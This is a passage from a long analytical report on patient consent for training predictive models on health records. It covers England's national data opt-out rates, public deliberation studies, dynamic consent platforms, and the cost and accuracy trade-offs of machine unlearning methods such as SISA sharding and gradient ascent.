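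The opt-out doesn't affect a patient's own care. Her doctors can still read her record, and using a trained model on it to decide whether she needs a follow-up visit would normally count as care. She can therefore keep her record out of some training data, but she can't use the opt-out to stop the hospital from scoring her. The opt-out also has exceptions for court orders, legal duties to share data and an overriding public interest, which covered the pandemic data collection behind Foresight. The separate GP opt-out stops the practice from releasing the record for research and planning.

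### From 2.7% to 5.6%

On 31 May 2026, 5.62% of patients had a national opt-out. Most of the growth since 2018 came in June 2021.

| Date | People with a national opt-out | Share of registered patients |
|---|---|---|
| 1 July 2018 | 1,602,910 | 2.71% |
| 7 March 2019 | 1,639,012 | 2.74% |
| 1 May 2021 | 1,650,355 | About 2.7% |
| 1 June 2021 | 1,757,764 | 2.89% |
| 1 July 2021 | 3,032,917 | 4.97% |
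| 1 November 2021 | About 3.3 million | 5.39% |
| March 2025 | About 3.46 million | 5.6% |
| 31 May 2026 | About 3.5 million | 5.62% |

On 12 May 2021, the government launched a scheme to copy the coded GP records of patients in England into a central database, with 23 June as the first deadline for refusing. Campaigners urged people to opt out, and the number of national opt-outs rose by 1,275,153 in June, according to NHS Digital's *National Data Opt-out, July 2021* (2021). Many of these people may have chosen the less effective form. *Opt out rates over time*, by the privacy campaigners medConfidential, points out that the health service clearly signposted only the national opt-out, although it was the GP opt-out that kept records inside the practice. The national rate nearly doubled that year, while the GP rate rose only from about 2.6% to 3.3%.

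Official counts put the opt-out rate before the jump at between 2.7% and 2.9%. NHS Digital changed its counting method in June 2020, so small differences across that date mean little, but the rate was within this range on either side of it. Two other accounts of the rate are too low. James Frith, the minister for health innovation, put it below 1% in a letter to MPs in August 2026, but 1% of registered patients would have been about 608,000 people, and NHS Digital's *National Data Opt-out, May 2021* (2021) counted 1,650,355. medConfidential gives 2.2%, a figure its own timeline dates to 2016.

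Frith's letter, which Parliament published as *Correspondence from Minister Frith* (2026), also reported that opt-outs had risen by about 60,000 in four months. *Health minister says mistrust of Palantir is pushing NHS patients to opt out* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes his concern about mistrust of Palantir, the American company whose software runs the NHS's Federated Data Platform. Frith attributed the rise to media interest rather than to anything the programme had done. This was about 0.1% of England's population, and the rise in June 2021 was about twenty times larger.

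Other patients have used data protection law instead. By the end of September 2026, more than 44,000 people had filed formal objections asking NHS England to stop the platform sharing, storing or using their data, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *44,000 object to Palantir's NHS data platform, the Guardian reports*. These people used the right to object, and 38 Degrees, a campaign group, organised the effort. The objectors are asking for more than the opt-out offers, because the opt-out doesn't affect how the NHS stores records or uses them for care. NHS England said it would respond under data protection law, which allows it to refuse if it can show compelling grounds. The health charity MedAct counts another 85,000 patients who have complained to their hospitals.

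### What people think they have chosen

Understanding Patient Data's *UK Patient Data Sentiment Tracker* surveyed 1,279 people aged 16 and over two weeks before the official count put the opt-out rate at 5.62%. Of those surveyed, 27% thought they had opted out, nearly five times the official rate. Another 36% did not know they could opt out, and 21% were unsure.

The gap can't be explained by the fact that the survey covered the whole UK while the national opt-out exists only in England. About 84% of the UK's people live in England, so even if every respondent from Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland had claimed to have opted out, about 13% of the English respondents would have had to make the same claim. The survey also left out younger children, who seldom have an opt-out, but excluding everyone under 20 would have raised the official rate for June 2021 only from 5.0% to about 5.8%. Some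 respondents may have had the GP opt-out in mind, though in 2014, when one form covered both opt-outs, almost everyone who had one had the other.

Most people who believe they have refused are probably wrong, and researchers can still get their records. medConfidential reports that earlier polls, which worded the question in various ways, found that around 20% of people believed they had refused. It calls these mistaken beliefs a bigger problem than GPs opting patients out without asking, which is the problem officials tend to raise, and it has a good case based on the numbers.

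The error also makes it hard to learn from the survey why people opt out. Respondents who said they had opted out were more confident than average that the NHS protects data (64% against 52%) and more supportive of using data to develop digital tools (42% against 35%). Understanding Patient Data concludes that opting out reflects informed caution and a wish for control more than outright opposition. That may be true of people who think they have opted out, but they don't look much like the people who actually have. For example, women in the survey reported fewer opt-outs than men, whereas official counts show more among women.

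People also opt out far less often than they say they will. A third of respondents remembered news stories about Palantir, and 41% of those said the stories made them more likely to opt out or stay opted out. That would be about 13% of UK adults, compared with the 0.1% of England's population who opted out over the summer.

### The work of refusing

Some of this difference comes from people saying they would refuse when they wouldn't, but official figures suggest that the procedure matters too. Until October 2018, a patient could ask the GP practice to record a refusal, and NHS Digital converted it into a national opt-out. *National Data Opt-Out updated figures* (2021), compiled by the patient group use MY data, shows monthly increases of between 5,751 and 10,695 opt-outs while this route was open, and between 250 and 857 in the four months after the conversions ended. A backlog of old requests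 may have inflated the earlier figures, but new refusals fell by about 95% when patients had to make them online or by phone instead of at the surgery.

Children's opt-out rates support the same conclusion. According to medConfidential, people over 13 have been able to opt out online since 2018, but a parent has had to post a paper form for a younger child. In June 2021 the opt-out rate rose from 3.15% to 6.37% among people in their thirties and from 2.89% to 6.04% among those in their forties, but only from 1.25% to 1.38% among children under ten. *NHS national data opt-outs* (Tazare, Henderson and colleagues, 2024) reports these figures but doesn't test an explanation. Many people in their thirties and forties have young children, and it would be odd if they objected to a database of their own records but not of their children's, so the paper form is a more likely reason for the smaller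 rise among children.

In the United States, where hospitals set their own procedures, refusing can be harder still. In *They said I could opt out of sharing my health data*, Rosenblat (2026) describes trying to opt out of sharing records through MyChart, a widely used patient portal, and a major hospital. She needed a notary, employees gave her wrong instructions, and the hospital did not follow its own policy. Her experience alone can't show how common this is, and she was refusing data sharing in general rather than the training of a model. But she is a technology researcher, and most patients would have given up sooner.

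Rosenblat also describes a Boston physician, Shira Fischer, who sought a speech therapist for her child in 2022. The clinic would not proceed unless she signed a form letting it record the sessions and use them for training. It's unclear whether that meant training staff or software. Fischer found another therapist, but a claimant who depends on a single agency couldn't have gone elsewhere.

Even after a person opts out, someone else has to act on the refusal. In 2018 NHS Digital discovered that a supplier of GP software had failed to pass on opt-outs that patients at some practices had registered since March 2015. NHS Digital stopped sharing the affected data, reported the error to the regulator and wrote to the patients to apologise. Like the survey respondents who wrongly think they have opted out, these patients were mistaken for up to three years, but they had followed the correct procedure.

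### Fuller disclosure

How many people agree also depends on what they hear beforehand. Lawrence, Kuram and colleagues (2025), in *Informed Consent for Ambient Documentation Using Generative AI in Ambulatory Care*, studied software at NYU Langone Health in New York that records a medical visit and drafts the doctor's notes. They surveyed 103 patients who had already come across it. When the description of the tool was brief, 84 (81.6%) agreed to its use. When it covered the AI features, how the data would be stored and which companies were involved, 57 (55.3%) agreed.

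About a third of those who had said yes, 27 people, would have changed their minds. Lawrence and colleagues recruited the patients through a commercial research app, which paid them $30 to fill in an hour-long survey that included imagined scenarios. Four in five had a college degree. Patients in a consulting room, with their own doctor waiting, might find it harder to say no. The longer text added several facts at once, so the study can't show which of them mattered. The companies' involvement is a plausible reason, because 59.2% of the patients did not want the vendor to have their data.

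The clinicians often couldn't have given the fuller version anyway, because many did not know how the vendor stored recordings. One recalled the product team saying that it would keep the data for up to a year and study the transcripts to improve the technology, which "didn't make me comfortable". Others guessed which patients would object and left the tool off for them. This may be considerate, but it means that a clinic's refusal figures leave out some patients who would have refused if asked.

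More information doesn't always reduce agreement. Heseltine-Carp, Thurtson and colleagues (2025), in *Opinions of the UK general public and stroke survivors*, asked about a project very close to this report's subject. Researchers in Devon and Cornwall plan to train models on the records of 118,736 patients to predict strokes up to ten years ahead, excluding anyone with a national opt-out. After reading about the project and its data protections, 60 of 61 online survey respondents thought it an appropriate use of NHS records. Everyone in the focus groups and hospital interviews agreed.

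Most of these people had had a stroke or were close to someone who had, and the project's own researchers explained the project to them, so their strong support isn't surprising. The contrast with New York probably has more to do with the kind of information people were given. The stroke patients learned about a medical purpose and security measures, while the New York patients learned about companies and storage. Two members of the stroke focus groups objected to commercial access, and the researchers assured them there would be none. The project's oversight committee, which includes patients, has since discussed sharing anonymised data with some commercial organisations and thought it appropriate if patients would benefit.

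Kuo, O'Hanlon and colleagues (2026), in *Public perceptions of health data sharing for artificial intelligence research*, found both reactions within the same groups. They gave 41 people in the UK three scenarios. Participants were most comfortable with a university cancer study that needed a few specific facts, and less comfortable with a general research database. They were wariest when a parent had to decide for a child and the data would go abroad and to companies. Many would accept a company making a profit if patients benefited. Participants wanted to know about each study and to be able to withdraw later, and one worried that data derived from their records might outlast the originals.

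### Who sets the default

When few people act, whoever sets the default decides for most of them. The largest recent measurement of this covers websites rather than patients. Site owners can publish a signal telling AI developers not to train on their pages. Lawenda (2026), in *Who sets the consent signal?*, looked for such signals on 3.4 million sites in Poland, the Czech Republic, Slovakia, Hungary and Germany, and found them on between 0.70% and 3.82% of sites, depending on the country.

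Lawenda then worked out who had set each signal by matching the sites' files against the standard templates of shop platforms and hosting companies. On platforms that opted customers out by default, 60% to 95% of sites carried the signal, compared with at most 2.1% where owners had to switch it on. Platforms' defaults accounted for 78% of the Czech opt-outs and 71% of the Slovak ones, but only 15% to 20% in the other three countries. The choice of sites may have inflated the Slovak figure, which was 30% in a random sample of registered domains. Lawenda calls this "delegated consent", a choice that a platform makes for its users but that someone reading the signal can easily mistake for the users' own.

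A shopkeeper who leaves a setting alone has less at stake than a patient, so the percentages won't carry over to hospitals. But in England, too, it is hard to tell who made the choice. In March 2019, 1% of GP practices accounted for 16% of all national opt-outs. According to medConfidential, NHS officials have claimed that some GPs opted out their patients without telling them. medConfidential responds that in 2018 the health service wrote to everyone whose opt-out it had converted, and no wave of surprised patients followed. It thinks that practices with high rates of GP opt-outs simply ask new patients directly when they register. If so, their rates give some indication of how many people would refuse if every practice asked. It concedes, though, that a few practices may have set the opt-out themselves as a precaution, and the published counts don't show who set each one.

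### What people choose after discussion

People answering a survey may never have thought about the matter. Deliberative exercises give a small group time, speakers and opposing arguments before asking for a view. NHS England and the health department commissioned one on the opt-out, and NHS England's *Cohort 3* (2025) describes the exercise. Organisers recruited 123 people in four English cities, and 106 were still taking part at the end of 18 hours of discussion. The participants heard from doctors, researchers and privacy groups.

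Most participants wanted to keep an opt-out system rather than move to opt-in. By the end, 77% accepted that patients should not be able to refuse the use of their data for planning and improving services. They saw this as part of a social contract with a free health service. They still wanted people to be able to opt out of research, where they worried more about who would use the data and why. Around a quarter saw a strong argument for allowing no opt-out at all.

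It is unclear how this would apply to a predictive model. A hospital that trains a model to find patients likely to return within 30 days could classify the work as either research or service improvement, much as an American hospital can under HIPAA. If it chose service improvement, the patients would lose their right to refuse. The participants noticed that the two categories overlap and asked for clear definitions and limits on exemptions.

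The organisers also spoke to 72 people from groups that such exercises tend to miss. Among them, transgender people, sex workers and survivors of domestic abuse were particularly likely to fear that someone could use even de-identified data against them. Most of the 72 saw choice as a right however secure the data was, and they were more divided about giving up that choice for planning. A mistaken or hostile use of a record could be dangerous for these people, so the 77% should not settle the question for them.

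medConfidential dismisses parts of the government's engagement programme as little better than "push polls", designed to justify changes officials already wanted, and complains that the organisers kept patients' full data protection rights off the agenda. The sponsors did have an interest in the answer. On the other hand, the participants also told them to simplify the system, let people tailor their choices and remind everyone of their current status, none of which makes refusal less likely.

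*Exploring Consent to Use Real-World Data in Lung Cancer Radiotherapy* (Kapadi, Turner-Uaandja and colleagues, 2025) reports how views on consent changed during a two-day citizens' jury in Manchester. The 24 jurors considered a study that would use anonymised hospital records to check whether a change in radiotherapy was working. They rated each form of consent separately, so one person could approve of several.

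| Form of consent | Approval at the start | Approval at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Simplified opt-in | 83% | 42% |
| Fully informed opt-in | 67% | 46% |
| No additional consent | 50% | 50% |
| Opt-out | Lower than for either opt-in | 79% |

The jurors came to think that opt-in would take patients' time, discourage many from joining and leave a less representative group in the data. Members of the study team may have influenced the jurors, since they gave some of the talks and sat in on the discussions. The study was also low-risk, because it only measured treatment that patients would receive anyway. The jurors might have voted differently if a welfare office had wanted to train a fraud model on past claims.

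Their verdict was conditional on patients knowing about the opt-out. In the final poll, everyone agreed that a health professional should explain the study in person and that patients should get a written sheet. England's national opt-out doesn't work like that. Participants in the NHS England exercise stressed how little they had known about it beforehand, so they too were endorsing a system in which people know they can refuse. Since 36% of adults have never heard of the national opt-out, it would be misleading to cite either group in support of it.

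### Do refusals spoil the data?

The main argument against letting people refuse is that the remaining records become misleading. Opt-out rates do vary. In June 2021, Tazare and colleagues found that 5.53% of women and 4.41% of men had opted out, and that local rates ranged from 2.31% in Doncaster to 11.35% in Oldham. They found no clear link between an area's opt-out rate and how deprived it was. Understanding Patient Data notes that some research suggests higher rates in some ethnic minorities, but the official statistics can't be used to check this because they don't record ethnicity.

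None of this shows whether people who opt out are sicker than those who don't, or respond differently to treatment. The opt-out removes the records needed to find out. Tazare and colleagues therefore say that the effect on research is "not quantifiable", and illustrate it with hypothetical studies.

One effect of opt-outs is a smaller sample. Researchers with records on 10 million adults want to detect a rise in a rare cancer from 1 to 1.22 cases per 100,000 people a year. With everyone included, they have an 80% chance of detecting it. If 5% of people opt out at random, the chance falls to 78%, and if 20% do, it falls to 71%. At the present opt-out rate, the chance of detection falls only slightly, even for a rare disease.

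Selective refusal is a more serious threat because a larger dataset won't fix it. In the other hypothetical study, anxiety and a rare cancer are unrelated, but both affect whether someone opts out. Among the people who remain, the two conditions can appear linked. Doctors might monitor anxious patients for a cancer they are no more likely to get than anyone else, and a model trained on the same records could raise those patients' scores.

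The size of the distortion depends on how much refusal rates differ between people with and without the outcome. In the earlier example, 120 of the 1,000 people with the same profile had the outcome. If 5.6% of the 1,000 refuse, which is the national rate, and those with the outcome are twice as likely to refuse as the rest, the score for that profile falls from 12.0% to about 11.4%. At Oldham's rate it would fall to about 10.8%. For the score to fall below 7% at the national rate, nearly everyone who refused would have to have had the outcome. But a small group with good reason to distrust the service could refuse at many times the national rate, and the model could become less accurate for that group without the overall results showing it.

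medConfidential goes further and says the best evidence is that opt-outs "have no material effect". It points out that the managers of England's cancer registry predicted catastrophe if the national opt-out applied to them, and that the registry survived. Researchers also used the pandemic GP dataset for years without the people who had a GP opt-out, and medConfidential says they would have publicised any damage. It adds that projects which look for harm and find none rarely publish that.

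This is a fair answer to claims that a 5% refusal rate ruins research, and nobody seems to have produced a measured example of that happening. But it doesn't show that refusals have no effect. Researchers who can't see the missing records may not know that a result is wrong, and the pandemic dataset lacked only about 3% of patients. A dataset can also work well for national totals but badly for a small group. A trusted team inside NHS England could settle much of this by comparing basic health measures, such as death rates, for people with and without an opt-out and publishing only the totals, though some of those who opted out would object to that too.

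The evidence on opt-in is better because researchers sometimes know a few facts about the people who did not join. Kho, Duffett and colleagues (2009) reviewed 17 such studies in *Written Informed Consent and Selection Bias in Observational Studies Using Medical Records*. About two-thirds of patients had agreed to the use of their records. Those who agreed often differed from the others in age, sex, income or health, but in no consistent direction, so model builders have no standard correction to apply.

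Patients who enroll can differ greatly from those who don't. A Canadian stroke registry had to get patients' written consent, and in its second phase it enrolled about half of those eligible. Tu, Willison and colleagues (2004) found in *Impracticability of Informed Consent in the Registry of the Canadian Stroke Network* that 6.9% of the enrolled patients died in hospital, compared with 21.7% of the rest. A model trained on the registry would have estimated the death rate at about 7%, when it was actually about 14%. The gap probably had less to do with refusal than with how hard it is to get a signature from someone who is dying, so it gives a strong reason not to require signatures from acutely ill patients but little reason to deny people an opt-out.

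### What 5.62% can show

NHS organisations and researchers could read the low rate as a sign that the other 94% approve. But the rate is the product of three things that it can't separate:

opt-out rate = share who know they can × share of those who want to × share of those who succeed

If 95% of patients know about the opt-out, 6% of those want it, and nearly all of them manage to register, the opt-out rate is about 5.6%. The rate is about the same if only 45% know, a quarter of those want it, and half of them give up or make a mistake while registering. Almost everyone in the first case has had a real choice and accepted the use of their data, whereas most people in the second have had no choice at all. The survey suggests that England is closer to the second case, at least in how many people know about the opt-out.

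The rate is more useful as a rough minimum for how many people object strongly enough to act, apart from any whose GPs decided for them. About 3.5 million people is a lot, and the jump in 2021 shows that the number can grow quickly when a scheme gets publicity and a deadline. The NHS can honour refusals on this scale and still run large studies, which weakens the argument of any hospital that says it can't offer patients a choice.

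The opt-out may cause model builders few problems partly because so few people know about it. medConfidential cites polling in which nearly half of respondents said they would opt out after hearing a neutral description of the current rules. Few would probably follow through, and the deliberations suggest that many people become more willing to share as they learn more. But if even 20% opted out, a model builder would have to take selective refusal much more seriously.

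The health service could learn how many patients object when they know how their records are used, and how many still don't answer, by writing to a random sample. The letter would explain in plain terms what happens to their records, including the training of models, and enclose a reply card with yes and no boxes. When the opt-out began in 2018, the NHS sent posters and handouts to GP practices. According to medConfidential, it wrote only to patients who had already opted out.

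## Does dynamic consent work, and can it reach a model already trained?

A reply card records what a patient wants on the day she fills it in, but the hospital may train its next model two years later for a different purpose. With dynamic consent, people see each proposed use of their data, usually on a website or app, and can change their answers over time.

In *Dynamic consent* (2014), Kaye, Whitley and colleagues set out the idea for biobanks, which store tissue and health data for research that nobody has planned yet. Contacting donors again for every project was slow and expensive, and some were hard to find, so biobanks often settled for broad consent. Kaye and colleagues thought software could make asking again cheap. The EnCoRe (Ensuring Consent and Revocation) project had built a prototype for biobank donors, according to *Patient Perspectives on Sharing Anonymized Personal Health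 Data Using a Digital System*. Researchers in South Tyrol, in northern Italy, developed a similar design after a 2003 Italian privacy law required them to get specific consent and renew it for new studies.

### From the login to the data store

Suppose a hospital offers such a system to Ruth, a patient with heart failure. She first has to prove who she is, so that nobody else can change her choices. *A user-driven consent platform for health data sharing in digital health applications* (Brückner, Dridi and colleagues, 2025) describes a platform that stores users' choices under pseudonyms and lets an outside body, such as a health insurer, confirm their identities. If a user skips the check, the platform treats that as a refusal.

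Ruth then sees a menu of uses. Under the scheme Kaye and colleagues describe, she can agree to a broad class of research, ask researchers to approach her about each study, or answer differently for different kinds of study. The organisers write the menu, and they can make some items compulsory. In the South Tyrol study known as CHRIS, nobody can take part without agreeing to data storage, but participants choose freely whether researchers may share their data through outside databases and what should happen to the data after their death (Mascalzoni, Melotti and colleagues, 2022, *Ten years of dynamic consent in the CHRIS study*).

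When a new use comes up, the organisers notify participants. RUDY, a British study of rare diseases of the bones, joints and blood vessels, emails its participants and sets the new consent option to "no" until they choose. *The RUDY study* (Teare, Hogg et al., 2017) reports that one round of fresh consent took two weeks this way, and estimates that letters and signed forms could have taken about six months.

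A changed choice has no effect unless the data store enforces it. Brückner and colleagues' platform holds the choices but not the health data, so when a user withdraws, it notifies the app, which must by contract stop sharing the data. Kaye and colleagues proposed encrypting each record together with a "sticky policy", machine-readable terms that stay with the record when researchers pass it on. Neither method can undo an analysis that someone has already run. Javaid, Forestier-Zhang and colleagues (2016) report in *The RUDY study platform* that the RUDY team stops releasing the affected data but doesn't destroy them, and that data it has already anonymised stay in use.

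### Two switches and two versions of a model

Ruth's hospital trained version 1 of a model in January 2024, using five years of records that included hers. The model estimates each patient's chance of returning within 30 days, and a nurse phones anyone whose chance is above 20%. In June 2024 the hospital gives patients one switch for training and another for scoring, both set to "on". It trains version 2 in January 2025.

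| Ruth's choice in June 2024 | Her record in version 1's training data | Her record in version 2's training data | Scoring after June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves both on | Included | Included | Continues |
| Turns training off | Included | Left out | Continues, with version 1 and then version 2 |
| Turns scoring off | Included | Included | Stops |
| Turns both off | Included | Left out | Stops |

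If Ruth dislikes a computer estimating her chance of coming back, turning off training won't help her, because version 2 will still score her using weights learned from other patients. Turning off scoring will stop the estimate, but she may also lose the nurse's call unless her doctor can arrange one. Neither switch removes her record's influence from version 1, which will keep scoring other patients until the hospital replaces it.

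Ruth's record could affect version 2 even with the training switch off. Developers sometimes save time by starting from the old version's weights and continuing to train on newer records. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues point out in *Machine Unlearning* (2019) that each training update reflects all the earlier ones. Her record could therefore influence version 2 through version 1's weights, although it isn't in version 2's data. To honour the switch fully, the hospital has to train version 2 from scratch.

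The hospital's software also has to be able to read Ruth's choices. *Consent about AI* (2026), a blog post about health data standards, shows how to write such choices in FHIR, a common format for exchanging health records. It uses separate codes for training a model, supporting a clinical decision and analysing a payment decision. Ruth could allow training and clinical support but refuse payment analysis, or allow training only on de-identified records. The scheme relies on the requesting software to report its purpose accurately, which the post describes as common in health care.

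The training code by itself doesn't distinguish a model that predicts readmissions from one that predicts unpaid bills. Ruth could instead give permission for one named AI system, but according to the post, a new version would need new permission, so her hospital would have to ask her again before running version 2.

### How often people change their settings

CTRL is an Australian dynamic consent website. *Evaluation of CTRL* (Haas, Madelli and colleagues, 2023) tested it in a study of inherited heart conditions. *Individuals’ preferences for future biological sample and genomic data sharing* (Haas, Madelli and colleagues, 2026) examined an adapted version that couples used in Mackenzie's Mission, a national genetic screening project. In these projects, as in CHRIS and RUDY, few people later changed a choice.

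| Project | People who could change a choice | People who did |
|---|---|---|
| CHRIS, 2011–2018 | 13,393 participants | 22 (0.16%) |
| RUDY, to March 2016 | 380 participants | 2, and one more withdrew |
| CTRL, 2020–2022 | 91 registered users | None |
| Mackenzie's Mission | 4,081 people who had made detailed choices on the portal | 272 (6.7%) |

*The practice of active patient involvement in rare disease research using ICT* reported that a Japanese version of RUDY had 17 registered participants, none of whom had changed a setting either.

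Most changes to consent answers looked more like people finishing the form than changing their minds. In CHRIS, the median change came 18 days after the original consent. In Mackenzie's Mission, 60.6% of the portal users' changes came within an hour of their first answer. Across the whole project, four in five changes replaced an "unsure", and only 168 of 1,785 changed a "yes" to a "no".

Mascalzoni and colleagues note that CHRIS participants valued being able to change their choices, though they seldom did so. That is a reasonable defence, since people can value a right they rarely use. But it is hard to tell whether someone who never changes a setting is content or has forgotten about the website, and England's low opt-out rate is ambiguous in the same way. CHRIS also had no comparison group with ordinary consent, and the people who ran the system wrote the assessment.

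Many people never reached the settings. In the heart study, CTRL supplemented ordinary consent. Only 15.5% of those offered it when they joined the study signed up, compared with 11.8% of those invited later by email. In Mackenzie's Mission, portal users had to open the page of detailed choices from a dashboard. About 23% made at least one choice, and most of the others never opened the page. A group of 86 people enrolled through a form that led everyone to the same questions, and 75 of them answered. A hospital could therefore get many more real choices by putting the questions where patients will see them.

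The majority who didn't answer had given broad consent on another page. Only 33.7% of those who did answer would let companies use their samples and data. If the broad consent covered companies, and the people who didn't answer felt much the same as those who did, about two-thirds of them had permitted something they wouldn't have agreed to if asked directly.

Some people stop taking part without changing their consent settings. CHRIS invited its early participants back years later, and *Cohort Profile* reports that 67.1% of 3,832 came. Another 21.3% refused or didn't respond, and the team lost touch with 7.7%. Missing a visit doesn't withdraw stored data, which participants had agreed CHRIS could keep for 30 years. Someone who has lost interest or trust may therefore stay in the training data for decades.

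Older people in CHRIS found the online system harder to use, so the team also offered paper information and took changes by phone. The participants in these studies were all research volunteers. Teare and colleagues call RUDY's participants "a uniquely motivated group", because people with rare diseases badly need the research. A welfare claimant whose records were used to train a fraud model never volunteered, and may not have reliable internet or want to log in to the welfare office's website. Uptake among claimants would probably be lower than in any of these studies.

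### More control, fewer choices

In *Designing and Evaluating Granular Consent for Data Sharing in Cardiac Disease Prevention* (2026), Pakianathan, Islambouli and colleagues showed two prototype consent forms to seven heart patients aged 55 to 74. One form fitted the choices on a single screen, while the other spread them over several and let patients decide which data each recipient could have. Ratings of effort, usability and control didn't differ significantly, as expected with only seven people. In interviews, most preferred the longer version but also wanted to spend little effort on consent, which the researchers summarize as wanting "better control but with lesser choices".

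Those two wishes can fit together. The patients wanted detailed control over recipients they distrusted, such as insurers and government bodies, and were happy with shortcuts when sharing with doctors and researchers. Ruth's hospital could ask one simple question about research and a more detailed one about payment decisions. Several patients also wanted the form to mention AI early, and one felt "powerless" in the face of AI. All seven already tracked their own health and were willing to share data, so the study provides little evidence about other patients.

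A larger experiment in Switzerland tested whether more control makes people more willing to contribute. Wildemann and Ambach (2026), in *Trust by Context, Not by Design?*, had 205 residents question a chatbot about upcoming votes, then asked them to donate their anonymised conversations to train an open-source AI model. Some first used a consent dashboard to limit who could use the data, where and for how long. Of these, 93.1% agreed to donate, compared with 90.3% of the others, a difference that could easily be chance. The donation was simulated, but participants learned this only afterwards.

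The dashboard was still useful, because 67.6% of the people who saw it limited the use of their data to academic research. A yes-or-no question would have recorded nearly everyone as willing and missed that limit. The share is close to the two-thirds in Mackenzie's Mission who did not agree to commercial use. But the Swiss participants were helping a civic project that would never judge them, and half of them came through the researchers' own networks or LinkedIn, so a benefits office shouldn't expect 92% of claimants to donate their files.

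### Can defaults prevent consent fatigue?

If organisations ask for consent too often, people may start to accept the notices without reading them, as many do with cookie banners. Suppose Ruth's hospital, insurer and local authority each run ten models and retrain them twice a year. If they asked her about every version, she would get 60 notices a year, more than one a week, and most would concern small updates. By the end of the year she might be agreeing out of habit, and her consent would mean very little.

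Kaye and colleagues reply that dynamic consent doesn't require constant decisions. A participant can give broad consent, ask for no updates, take a break when she is ill, or let a relative or carer use the system for her. Ruth might decide in advance to allow models for patient care, refuse models for payment decisions and be asked about anything else. If four of the 60 versions were for neither purpose, she would get four notices.

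This answers the objection about workload, but it makes the initial rule much more important. If the hospital writes the rule and Ruth never changes it, the hospital has chosen for her, as web platforms do for site owners who leave a setting alone. RUDY keeps new uses off by default, which protects participants who don't respond. The same default in a hospital would remove many ordinary patients from the training data and create the selection problems that opt-in has caused in medical registries. A "yes" default would keep the data fuller, but it wouldn't protect patients who don't know about it.

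A relative can help someone who finds the website difficult, provided the relative knows what that person wants. But delegation shifts the work to the relative without reducing it, since a daughter who manages her mother's account gets the same 60 notices unless she too sets a rule.

Notices can also fail to prompt any action. In the CTRL study, the team emailed 50 people who had asked to be told whenever researchers received their data, and none of them logged back in. But in Mackenzie's Mission, 43 people changed their choices after an email announced that the portal would close. This suggests that people respond better to a notice that gives them a decision and a deadline than to news of something that has already happened. Organisations could send separate notices only when the label, decision or user changes, and list routine updates once a year.

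### Why deleting a record leaves the model unchanged

Suppose Ruth turns off the training switch and also asks the hospital to delete her record. The hospital may have to keep her medical notes for her care, but it can erase her row from the training file. Erasing the row doesn't change version 1, because training has already used it to set the weights and the model runs without the file. Version 1 will give every patient the same score as before.

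The hospital can't find Ruth's contribution in the weights and subtract it either, because each weight reflects thousands of patients. But it can delete her row, train again from scratch and replace the old model. Pistilli and Trevelin's conclusion that consent "cannot be meaningfully withdrawn" after training is therefore too strong for many of the models that hospitals and welfare offices use. *Machine Unlearning as Private Retroactive Algorithms* (2026) credits Cao and Yang with defining successful removal in 2015 by comparison with a model retrained without the deleted data, a standard it calls "perfect retraining".

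An ordinary computer could probably repeat the final training in minutes for a logistic regression as small as Hello Baby's. Testing and approving the new version would take more work, since a few patients near the cut-off may move across it. A hospital with a model of this size can't honestly say that withdrawal is technically impossible, though it may reasonably decline to release a new version every time somebody withdraws.

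Bourtoule and colleagues argue that differential privacy can't replace unlearning, because it limits a record's contribution without reducing it to zero. If a hospital offered Ruth a strict limit instead of unlearning, that may be enough if she fears exposure, but not if she objects to helping the hospital build the model at all.

### Retraining a twentieth of the data

Retraining takes much more computation for large neural networks, which are models with many layers of weights. Bourtoule and colleagues proposed SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated) training, which avoids retraining the whole model.

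Suppose the hospital has 40,000 records. It divides them at random into 20 shards of 2,000, trains a separate model on each shard, and combines the 20 outputs into one prediction. Ruth's record is in shard 7, so it can affect only that shard's model. If she withdraws, the hospital retrains that model on the shard's remaining 1,999 records, about a twentieth of the data, and leaves the other 19 models alone.

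Slicing saves more time. The hospital divides each shard into, say, 50 slices of 40 records, adds them one at a time during training, and saves a copy of the model before each addition. If Ruth's record is in slice 31, retraining can start from the copy saved before that slice was added.

The amount of retraining that sharding avoids falls quickly as more people withdraw. With 20 shards, a random deletion misses any given shard 95% of the time, so 20 deletions all miss it with probability 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. On average, the 20 deletions affect about 64% of the shards, or roughly 13.

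| Random deletions handled together | Share of the 20 shards to retrain |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 23% |
| 20 | 64% |
| 60 | 95% |

Bourtoule and colleagues found that sharding stops saving time at about three requests per shard, which here would be 60 requests, or 0.15% of the hospital's 40,000 patients. Sharding helps more if the hospital acts on each request immediately. Retraining one shard for each of 20 requests takes about as long as one full training run, while handling them without shards would take 20 full runs.

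The method also makes the model less accurate. With 20 shards and 50 slices, Bourtoule and colleagues handled eight deletions from a dataset of shopping records 4.63 times as fast as full retraining, and lost less than two percentage points of accuracy. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, handling 39 deletions was only 1.36 times as fast, and accuracy on one standard measure fell by 19.45 percentage points. Starting from a model already trained on other data made that loss much smaller.

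In a hospital, this loss could fall mostly on patients with rare conditions. If only ten of the 40,000 patients have a condition, their records can appear in at most ten shards, so at least half of the 20 models will be trained without any examples of it. A design that reduces the retraining needed after a withdrawal could therefore worsen predictions for patients whose cases are already difficult to predict.

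*Machine Unlearning as Private Retroactive Algorithms* notes that deleting some records may weaken the privacy of those that remain. If only two patients share a profile and one withdraws, exact removal can change the score for that profile in a way that reveals what happened to the other, as in a differencing attack.

### Faster methods that are hard to check

Approximate unlearning adjusts a trained model's weights until the model behaves roughly as if it had never seen the record. A 2025 survey of privacy technologies, also titled *SoK*, reports that faster methods remove the record's influence less completely. One common technique, gradient ascent, reverses ordinary training by adjusting the weights to increase the model's error on the record instead of reducing it.

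If Ruth withdraws her record from training but lets the hospital keep scoring her, gradient ascent would push the model to make mistakes on records like the one she withdrew. Her next score could then be less accurate than if she had never been in the data. Retraining doesn't add this kind of error. Any test of an unlearning method should check whether the model still scores her accurately after she withdraws.

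Sharma, Chunchu and colleagues (2026) tested gradient ascent and three other methods of removing records from a trained model in *REMEDI*. They trained language models on 30,257 hospital records to recognise ten common conditions, such as diabetes and heart failure, from the notes available at admission. They then tried to remove sets of records, the smallest with 64. In one version of the test, half of the deleted records closely resembled records that were kept. The methods that made the models forget more also tended to make them less accurate, and they were mostly unsuitable when a patient could have several conditions at once. Diabetes and coronary artery disease often occur together, so pushing a model away from one patient's diagnoses can damage what it has correctly learned from other patients.

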